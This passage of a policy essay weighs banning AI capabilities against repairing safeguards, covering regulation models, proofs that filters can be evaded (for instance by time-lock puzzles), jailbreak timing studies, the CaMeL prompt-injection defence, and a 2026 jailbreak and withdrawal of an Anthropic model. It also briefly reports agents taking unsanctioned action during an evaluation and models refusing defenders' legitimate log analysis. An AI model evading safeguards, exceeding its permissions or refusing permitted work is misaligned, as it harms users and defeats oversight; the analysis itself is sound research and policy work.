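Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, reply that a government must also find and punish hidden suppliers, who spend money to avoid capture. The cost depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much people cut their purchases when the price rises. For illegal drugs, most estimates are around −0.5, though they vary widely. At that elasticity, enforcement that raises the price by 10 percent cuts consumption by only 5 percent. Buyers then spend about 5 percent more in total, and in a competitive market the extra money pays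 for smuggling and evasion. With demand this inelastic, a war on drugs would be worthwhile only if the harm to others were more than twice the value to users.

Becker and colleagues conclude that a tax can reduce consumption more than a ban can. The government punishes only sellers who evade the tax, severely enough that they would be better off paying it. Most sellers then stay legal, and the police have few cases to pursue. This assumes that the government can set the right punishment and that illegality itself does not put off many buyers. The evidence on the second assumption is unclear.

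A repaired AI product can work like a taxed drug, giving people a lawful version that most of them prefer. A government that chooses a ban has to reduce s through enforcement instead. In the example with H at 10,000, each percentage point of use that enforcement stops saves 9 a year, so extra enforcement is worthwhile if it costs less than 9 a year per point. Studies of gambling restrictions and export controls give some idea of how large s has been after real bans.

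### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The formula treats each year separately, but some decisions can't be reversed in later years. A developer can stop offering a chatbot, but can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, used the example of building on wild land to show that waiting can have a value of its own. Someone who preserves the land can still build on it later, but building on it can't be undone. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the future is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

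Suppose an incident is equally likely to cost 1,000 or 7,000, and a year of testing would show which. On the earlier figures, the repaired capability is worth 70 a year if an incident costs 1,000 and −50 a year if it costs 7,000, an average of 10. An irreversible release today is therefore worth 100 on average over ten years.

If the government suspends the capability for a year and allows it afterwards only if the harm turns out to be 1,000, the public has an even chance of gaining 70 a year for nine years, which is worth 315. This ignores enforcement costs, displacement and the lower value people place on distant benefits. If the government could reverse a release, allowing the capability today would be worth 325, because the public would also get the first year's benefit.

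Waiting helps only if information about the harm arrives while the capability is suspended. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would. If only real use can reveal the harm, the government knows no more after a year's suspension than before, and the capability is worth 90 instead of 100. The argument for a suspension is therefore much stronger when researchers can study the danger in a laboratory.

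*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. The technology raises growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. In the paper's illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology cannot then switch back. The yearly damage is one to five times an industry's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the 20 percent chance slightly, to about 8 percent after 20 years.

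Faster improvement in a new technology calls for slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage. It also makes later benefits larger, so a short delay matters less. If the older technology improves by 2 percent a year, the best policy takes about 40 years to spread the new one everywhere when it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 percent. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption instead.

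Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. One of their remedies is to bar the industries with the greatest potential for harm from using the technology until a set date. But their model doesn't include repairing safeguards. They acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse, and that they assume society learns at the same speed no matter how little it uses the technology.

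In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning through both waiting and use. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may expand a technology in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or how much it stands to gain. An earlier model, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax and a hard limit on quantity. A suspension is the special case in which the limit is temporarily zero.

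Whether a suspension reduces risk also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during a period of rapid AI progress. A one-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk over the whole period, by 0.117, or by 0.255 if developers use the pause to move computing power into safety research. But a pause that begins after about 16 months increases the risk, because the existing models are already dangerous by then and there is less future danger for new knowledge to prevent.

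Companies might not choose to delay deployment, even when delay would benefit everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which the option to wait is worth little to either. A financial penalty for deploying an unsafe system raises the threshold at which a developer is willing to deploy. The penalty has to apply before any catastrophe, for example to deployment without a safety certificate, because nobody would be left to pay it after an extinction.

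### Combining tests, approval and liability

Regulators can combine instruments. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone. When testing was cheap, combining it with liability for harm came close to the best outcome. Rebelo said in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024) that a ban on high-risk uses removes one class of risk but does nothing about algorithms that regulators wrongly consider safe. Testing every algorithm, however, wastes effort on trivial changes.

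The later version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), examines why taxes and liability fall short. In its model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. A developer who thinks harm is impossible expects to pay no damages, so liability doesn't deter them. A tax adjusted to each developer's beliefs would work in principle, but developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

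The best policy in this version has two stages. The regulator either allows release or restricts the algorithm to a limited group of test users, and then uses the test results to approve it or order its withdrawal, so a ban can follow a failed test. If the first release is irreversible, the best policy is to allow the algorithm when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise.

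Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs about the risk. Their result therefore holds only if the regulator is better informed than the optimistic developers, and it does not show how much harm a mistaken regulator would cause.

### Very small chances of ruin

All of these models weigh chances against benefits. Supporters of the precautionary principle say this is wrong for some dangers. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the strongest form of this argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Their concern is ruin, meaning total and irreversible failure. Society can recover from an ordinary loss and average it against later gains, but ruin leaves no later gains to offset it. Small risks also add up, so a 1 percent chance of ruin each year becomes a 63 percent chance over a century. Taleb and colleagues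 therefore want anyone proposing an action that carries such a risk to show with near-certainty that it is safe, however large the benefit.

In the formula, ruin means that H is infinite. Any chance of an incident then makes the repair infinitely bad, but a ban that some use escapes is infinitely bad too. The better policy is therefore the one that makes ruin less likely, which is the ban only if s is below p/q. Even someone who fully accepts the precautionary argument should oppose a ban that pushes enough people towards more dangerous versions.

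Critics object that the principle can forbid everything, because almost any choice carries some tiny chance of ruin. Even a ban might delay a vaccine that the world later needs. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid forbidding everything by limiting the principle to dangers that could spread globally. They apply it to genetically modified organisms but treat the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited. The result then depends largely on who classifies the danger, and people disagree about how to classify AI.

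*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the possibility that a regulator will dramatically overestimate a catastrophe and so prohibit or delay AI. In the earlier example, with s at 10 percent, a regulator who believes that H is 10,000 when it is really 1,000 will choose the ban and lose 75 a year compared with the repair. A regulator who believes that H is 1,000 when it is really 10,000 will choose the repair and lose only 15 a year compared with the ban. If H is really 100,000, that loss rises to 915 a year.

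## Proofs and laboratory tests of AI safeguards

The formula for comparing a ban with a repair depends on p, the yearly chance of an incident after the safeguards are repaired. If no repair can bring p low enough, the safeguards are unrepairable in the strongest sense. Computer scientists have looked for evidence of this by proving theorems about what filters can do, and by having skilled people attack real safeguards and timing them.

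### What the proofs rule out

Most of the proofs build on a 1936 result by the mathematician Alan Turing, who showed that no single method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever.

Suppose a company claims its filter can read any computer program and correctly report whether running it would delete the user's files. Someone could take any program X and write a second program that runs X in a sealed area and then deletes the files. The second program deletes the files exactly when X finishes, so the filter's report would show whether X finishes. No method can determine this for every X, so no such filter can exist.

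Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied this reasoning to chatbots, which can write programs. They acknowledged that the theorem strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory, so they added a second result for answers of limited length. This result assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a harmful one in code, so a filter that must stop every harmful answer has to block everything. Chatbots in 2023 made too many mistakes to fully meet the first assumption, but tools for running code would bring them closer.

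Companies usually want a filter that costs much less to run than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter can fail completely. The proof hides a harmful request in an ordinary-looking prompt by locking it inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long computation to open. The small filter passes the prompt because it doesn't have time to open the puzzle, and the large model then opens it and reads the request.

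The result assumes that such puzzles exist, and it depends on a model that Ball and colleagues designed to solve them, whose behaviour they concede may be contrived. The theorem therefore shows that some possible model defeats every filter that uses little computation, but not that today's chatbots do. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that experts had considered theoretical to take more than 60 million dollars from the cryptocurrency system Ethereum.

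They also proved that a filter on the model's answers can fail even if it runs longer than the model does. The theorem assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check in advance. A long business plan with a hidden bad consequence might be an example, but an answer that openly describes how to build a bomb is not.

Both theorems assume that the filter sits outside the model and cannot see its internal workings. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from within the model. This is an argument for a different kind of repair, and a government could accept it without banning anything.

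AI agents raise a further difficulty because they can write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson proved in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) that no algorithm can predict, for every agent with a general-purpose computer, whether it will run a dangerous program. Real agents have limited time and memory, so the question is answerable in principle, but the only general method is to simulate the agent, which can take an impractical amount of computing. They also showed that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so certifying each agent does not establish that the group is safe.

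### Why an imperfect filter can be adequate

A perfect filter blocks every harmful answer and lets all the others through, which rules out simply blocking everything. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) showed in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for a rule against programs that would do damage. When there is no such algorithm, every filter gets infinitely many texts wrong.

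A filter can make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only rarely, just as infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a billion but people hardly ever meet one by chance. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error. For any given pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The theorem does not show how to build such a filter, but it does not rule out coming close to one.

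A low average error offers little protection against attackers. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from attackers, the attackers' success rate and the harm each success does. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten works and each success costs a million dollars, the expected loss is at least 100 dollars per use, even if the filter never makes a mistake with honest customers.

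The proofs affect how lawmakers should write rules. No filter can guarantee that a system will never produce harmful advice, so a law requiring this would work as a ban if courts enforced it literally. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules state a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to and the attackers the safeguards must withstand. The Fifth Circuit similarly told the EPA to decide how much risk from asbestos was acceptable before choosing a remedy. Amer and colleagues add that their proof does not settle whether a government should prohibit a technology.

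### How long a jailbreak takes

Since proofs can't supply an error rate, evaluators measure how hard safeguards are to break. The largest public record of these tests is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had by then studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. The Institute's staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, and they had found one in every system whose safeguards they tested.

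The Institute recorded how long an expert took to get answers to forbidden biology questions from two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes because the expert could use a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

This comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. Elsewhere the Institute found much less progress, and some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The Institute concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. Many weak products therefore lack better safeguards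 that already exist, and a regulator could require developers to add them.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which the company invited the public to attack classifiers that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and each needed at least 33. That average leaves out the other 335 people, so it doesn't show how long they would have needed.

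The successful attackers also got worse answers than an unprotected model would have given. Their answers contained fewer of the important details on seven of the eight questions, and scored about 70 percent as high as the unprotected model's over all eight. Part of the gap exists because attackers moved on once an answer passed.

Anthropic reports that it can often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, while an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. These figures can be used to estimate how often a safeguard would be down. Suppose one skilled attacker works full time, needs 50 hours (about six working days) to find each new jailbreak, and starts again as soon as the last one is repaired. The safeguard is then down about 14 percent of the time if every repair takes one working day, and about 62 percent if every repair takes ten. This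 estimate assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak at once, which favours the developer, and that the next one is no harder to find, which favours the attacker.

Automation may help attackers break safeguards faster. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert labour are a less useful measure of a safeguard if a computer can do the work, so a finding such as "seven hours" should be reported with its date.

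### Limits outside the model

A November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) found that prompt injection attacks were succeeding less often than before, but that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt were independent, the success rate would be roughly 7 percent per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Strangers get many attempts against an agent that reads a busy inbox.

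External limits avoid this problem because they don't depend on judging the text. Amer and colleagues proved that a monitor can be perfect if people can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. The monitor blocks a listed action, such as a payment above 100 dollars, when a program tries it, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

This guarantee does not cover harm caused by words. If the forbidden act is giving someone dangerous advice, the monitor has to judge the advice before delivering it, and the earlier impossibility result applies again. A list of approved tools can also fail. Franco and Gershenson point out that approving a tool that can run any program approves every program.

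In 2025 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a design called CaMeL that applies external limits to prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that a plumber has emailed. CaMeL divides the work as follows:

1. One AI model sees only the user's request and writes the steps: find the plumber's email, read the amount and account number, make the payment.
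2. A second model reads the email. It can pass back the amount and account number, but it has no power to act.
3. An ordinary program carries out the steps. It records where each piece of information came from and checks a set of rules before each action.

If a stranger plants an instruction to forward the user's passwords in the email, it cannot add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the email. The stranger could still change the account number. Someone could stop that by writing a rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has approved, but the protection depends on that rule being written.

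CaMeL's protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. It works poorly when the steps of a task depend on what a document says, such as when a user asks an agent to do everything on a list from their manager. It also can't stop a planted lie from appearing in a summary, because writing a summary breaks no rule.

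CaMeL is good evidence against banning agents outright because of prompt injection. It shows that a repair can guarantee some properties whatever the model outputs, with drawbacks that many users would accept. The guarantee holds only if the program controls every action. During a routine evaluation in 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Any limits on that test did not cover everything the agents could do.

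### Removing a capability in training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing documents on the subject from its training text. This acts like a ban inside the model, because it leaves no capability for a safeguard to guard. Developers can exempt some users from a classifier, as Anthropic does for some customers it has checked, but they can't make such exceptions with a model that never learned the material.

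In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They compared these with models trained on the unfiltered data. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, but their general abilities did not suffer.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. According to the earlier version of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Stephen Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

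The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the researchers were testing their own method. They found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore restrains an agent that can search the web less than a chatbot that relies on memory. As models get better at doing their own research, they may work out more of what the filter removed.

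Results are less encouraging for specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning could, in some cases, quickly restore knowledge that filtering had removed. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that filtering was effective and selective for protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning.

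Filtering training data probably works better against biological weapons than against hacking. Biological weapons work depends partly on specialised documents, which a developer can leave out. Hacking depends largely on ordinary programming, so removing enough text to prevent it would also leave the model unable to write software.

### Models that people can download

Safeguards are hardest to repair when the developer has published the model's weights. The developer of a hosted model runs it on its own computers and can change the safeguards for every user at once. A user who downloads the weights controls that copy of the model and any safeguards attached to it.

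| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer can retrain after a jailbreak | Users can remove them cheaply, and no fix reaches existing copies |
| Classifier | Screens every request | Users can switch it off |
| Monitoring and account bans | Developer can spot misuse and cut off the account | Developer sees nothing |
| Filtered training data | Holds unless someone supplies the knowledge | Holds until someone trains the knowledge back in |
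| Spending cap set by a bank | Holds | Holds, because the bank enforces it |

Three of the five safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. This is why *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of research it led, calls suppressing knowledge after training plausible only when people use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

Users can remove the safeguards from a model they download, which is a problem mainly for misuse, where the user wants the safeguard gone. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, so someone running a downloaded agent has good reason to keep a defense like CaMeL switched on. Anyone who concludes that safeguards on downloadable models are unrepairable should therefore specify which danger the conclusion covers.

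*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed developers' technical documents and found that few reported any measures to make their models resist tampering, or any tests of that resistance. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders have little evidence for judging the safeguards. Requiring a tampering test before release would be milder than banning release, and it would show whether the safeguards are enough without a ban.

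Downloadable models also limit what repairing a hosted model can achieve. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best hosted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even a perfect safeguard on hosted models would therefore keep a hacking capability from most attackers for only a few months. The Institute calls this period an adaptation buffer and argues that it is useful because defenders can prepare during it. A ban that applied only to hosted models would delay attackers by the same few months and also take the capability away from honest customers.

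### What laboratory tests leave out

The testers in these experiments differ from real attackers in ways that can make safeguards look either weaker or stronger than they are. Anthropic's testers received marks on their answers, and those who succeeded on the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of marking. A criminal has no such marker and may not know whether an answer is right. But a criminal can wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak, and the 10-minute result shows how much time that saves.

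Anthropic also warned that the classifiers in its public test differed from the ones it later deployed. The deployed ones were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be weaker. Attackers may also improve as they become familiar with this type of defence.

Getting an answer from a model also doesn't mean someone can do harm with it. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its jailbreak tests don't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a beginner could use it. In a separate study, the Institute asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher for those who used AI than for those who had only the internet. This is evidence of marginal risk, but someone who can write workable instructions may not be able to carry them out, let alone mount an attack.

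Jailbreak tests also don't measure how much a safeguard hinders defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Commey, the company's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a model they ran on their own computers. A stricter filter would have scored better in a jailbreak test but wouldn't have helped the staff any more.

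None of these measurements gives p, the yearly chance of an incident. Estimating p from a jailbreak test would require knowing how many people will try, how many will succeed, and how many of those will go on to cause a disaster. Suppose 1,000 people try in a year and 1.2 percent succeed, the rate in Anthropic's test among those who passed the first question. If one in 100 of those 12 successful attackers goes on to cause a disaster, p is about 12 percent. If one in 10,000 does, p is about 0.1 percent. In the earlier example with a harm of 10,000, the ban and the repair came out nearly equal when p was 2 percent, so the choice between them depends on the share of successful attackers who go on to cause a disaster, which jailbreak tests don't measure.

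## AI products restricted after release: Claude Fable 5 and Grok

Laboratory tests can't show what customers, attackers and governments will do once a product is on the market. Two products that governments restricted in 2026 give some evidence of this. The US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, over a possible hacking risk. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made millions of sexualised images at the request of users of the social network X.

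### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so only a small group of organisations that defend software could use it. Fable 5 was open to everyone, with classifiers that looked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead.

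| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them for all users |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
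| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained several software vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call about something else, and that White House officials sent him to the Treasury secretary. At least five other companies also called officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

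The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source close to Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes but no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived that afternoon and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

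David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the next day that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Under the final terms, which went beyond a patch, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's report for Reuters. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to let government testers examine its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

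### The safety margin and what it blocks

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, and what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

That figure measures how the classifier performs against one known technique, not against unreported techniques or changes attackers make to the known one after it stops working. Even with the known technique, an attacker who tries often enough may get through. Anthropic monitors accounts and keeps users' data for 30 days partly to catch people who keep trying. It wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

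Anthropic therefore relies on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. Someone who gets into the margin hasn't yet reached anything dangerous, but all users lose the harmless uses it blocks. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says Amazon's researchers got into the margin but not past it.

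Two figures indicate how much the margin blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that fewer than 5 percent of early sessions involved a fallback to the weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of its tasks. Both figures predate the new classifier, which Anthropic says flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though it did not say by how much.

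People who defend software lose more than these averages suggest. Anthropic reported in its technical documentation that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because the classifiers pass those tasks to Opus 4.8. The public gets a stronger model for most purposes but little improvement in security work. In that field, the safeguard has much the same effect as a ban that exempts organisations with access to Mythos 5.

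Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, argues in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the repair made matters worse. She writes that debugging is defenders' daily work, while attackers can use foreign models and models they run themselves, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5.

Safeguards can block fewer harmless requests as classifiers improve. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but professional work in virology and drug development still doesn't. A regulator relying in August on a June measurement of the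 safeguards' burden would have overestimated it.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic mainly argued that Fable 5 added little risk beyond that of other available models. It gave the task from Amazon's report to less capable models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was closed.

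Anthropic's description of the jailbreak changed slightly over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, mentioned a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its 30 June account mentioned the exploit code and called the whole episode routine defensive work. Defenders do write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, so that description may be fair. But Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block, so the safeguards let through something close to what they were built to stop.

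Officials worried more about the capabilities behind the safeguards than about the answers Amazon had obtained. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using a system that Anthropic had held back as too dangerous. Someone who bypasses them for a trivial request might do so again for a serious one. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's view that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

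Testers can investigate whether one breach predicts a worse one. Anthropic's outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But within hours the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that worked on single questions, and within days it had extended this to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic called the institute's work progress towards a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes these results from Anthropic's documentation. The institute's result supports the officials' worry better than anything that has emerged from Amazon's report.

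Anthropic also argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases by the leading companies would essentially halt. This is a strong objection to a rule that safeguards must never fail, and press accounts said officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only the most capable models. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the government first. But other companies were close to that level, and later in June OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

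Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. If so, Anthropic could have repaired the safeguards but would not, and a suspension that lasts until the repair is a sensible response. The new classifier did come after the order. Anthropic held that the finding did not call for a recall, so any refusal rested on a judgement about severity that the government disputed.

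Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. The government sent its directive as a confidential letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published on 16 June. The letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

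Most of the technical detail therefore comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. It reports that government testers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this is its own summary of their view. Moussouris read Amazon's report, which she had received from Anthropic, and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with it. She has long opposed controls of this kind.

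The laws on lawn darts and binary options require a regulator to explain why milder measures won't do. For Fable 5, the Commerce Department did not have to. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, casts doubt on whether the department had the power to act at all, since someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model itself. As a milder measure, the department could have made the classifier that ended the suspension a condition of keeping the model on sale, which would have spared cyber defenders 18 days without the model. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restriction, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

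### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers only hacking and scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other public models can do the same |
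| Breadth | How many different targets or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns it into a working attack | It takes skill and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | A trusted researcher has kept it confidential |

The total gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, when no near-term mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to patch.

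The capability gain score changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have been severe if no other tool could find it, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

This scale would have made the argument in June more precise. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding rates CJS-0, because weaker models matched it. An official who disagreed would have had to name something the jailbreak unlocked that those models couldn't do, and a third party could have checked that claim by running the same tests.

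The scale is an incomplete test for bans. A ban is easiest to justify when a jailbreak is severe and nobody can fix it in time, but the scale combines severity and ease of repair into one level. A critical jailbreak with a patch due tomorrow could get the same level as a less severe one with no patch expected. A regulator would need to record the expected repair time separately. The scale also leaves out the capability's value to honest users. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations immediately, which commits it to repairing the model rather than withdrawing it.

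The moving baseline creates another difficulty. If a careless company releases a powerful hacking model with no safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking everyone else's models falls. The lower score is appropriate when deciding whether to restrict one product, because restricting it would achieve little. But every product could score low while the danger from all of them together rises.

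The think tank CNAS proposes a different set of axes, which cover how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people could reproduce it, and whether it works on a single question or throughout a long agentic task. Anthropic has no separate axis for the last of these. CNAS would also have government agencies reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, instead of leaving the scoring to developers. The response would depend on the risk, ranging from patching, to limiting access to people who have proved their identity, to ending public access. A regulator who worked through those options in order would be applying something close to the least burdensome test in the asbestos case.

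### Sexualised images made with Grok

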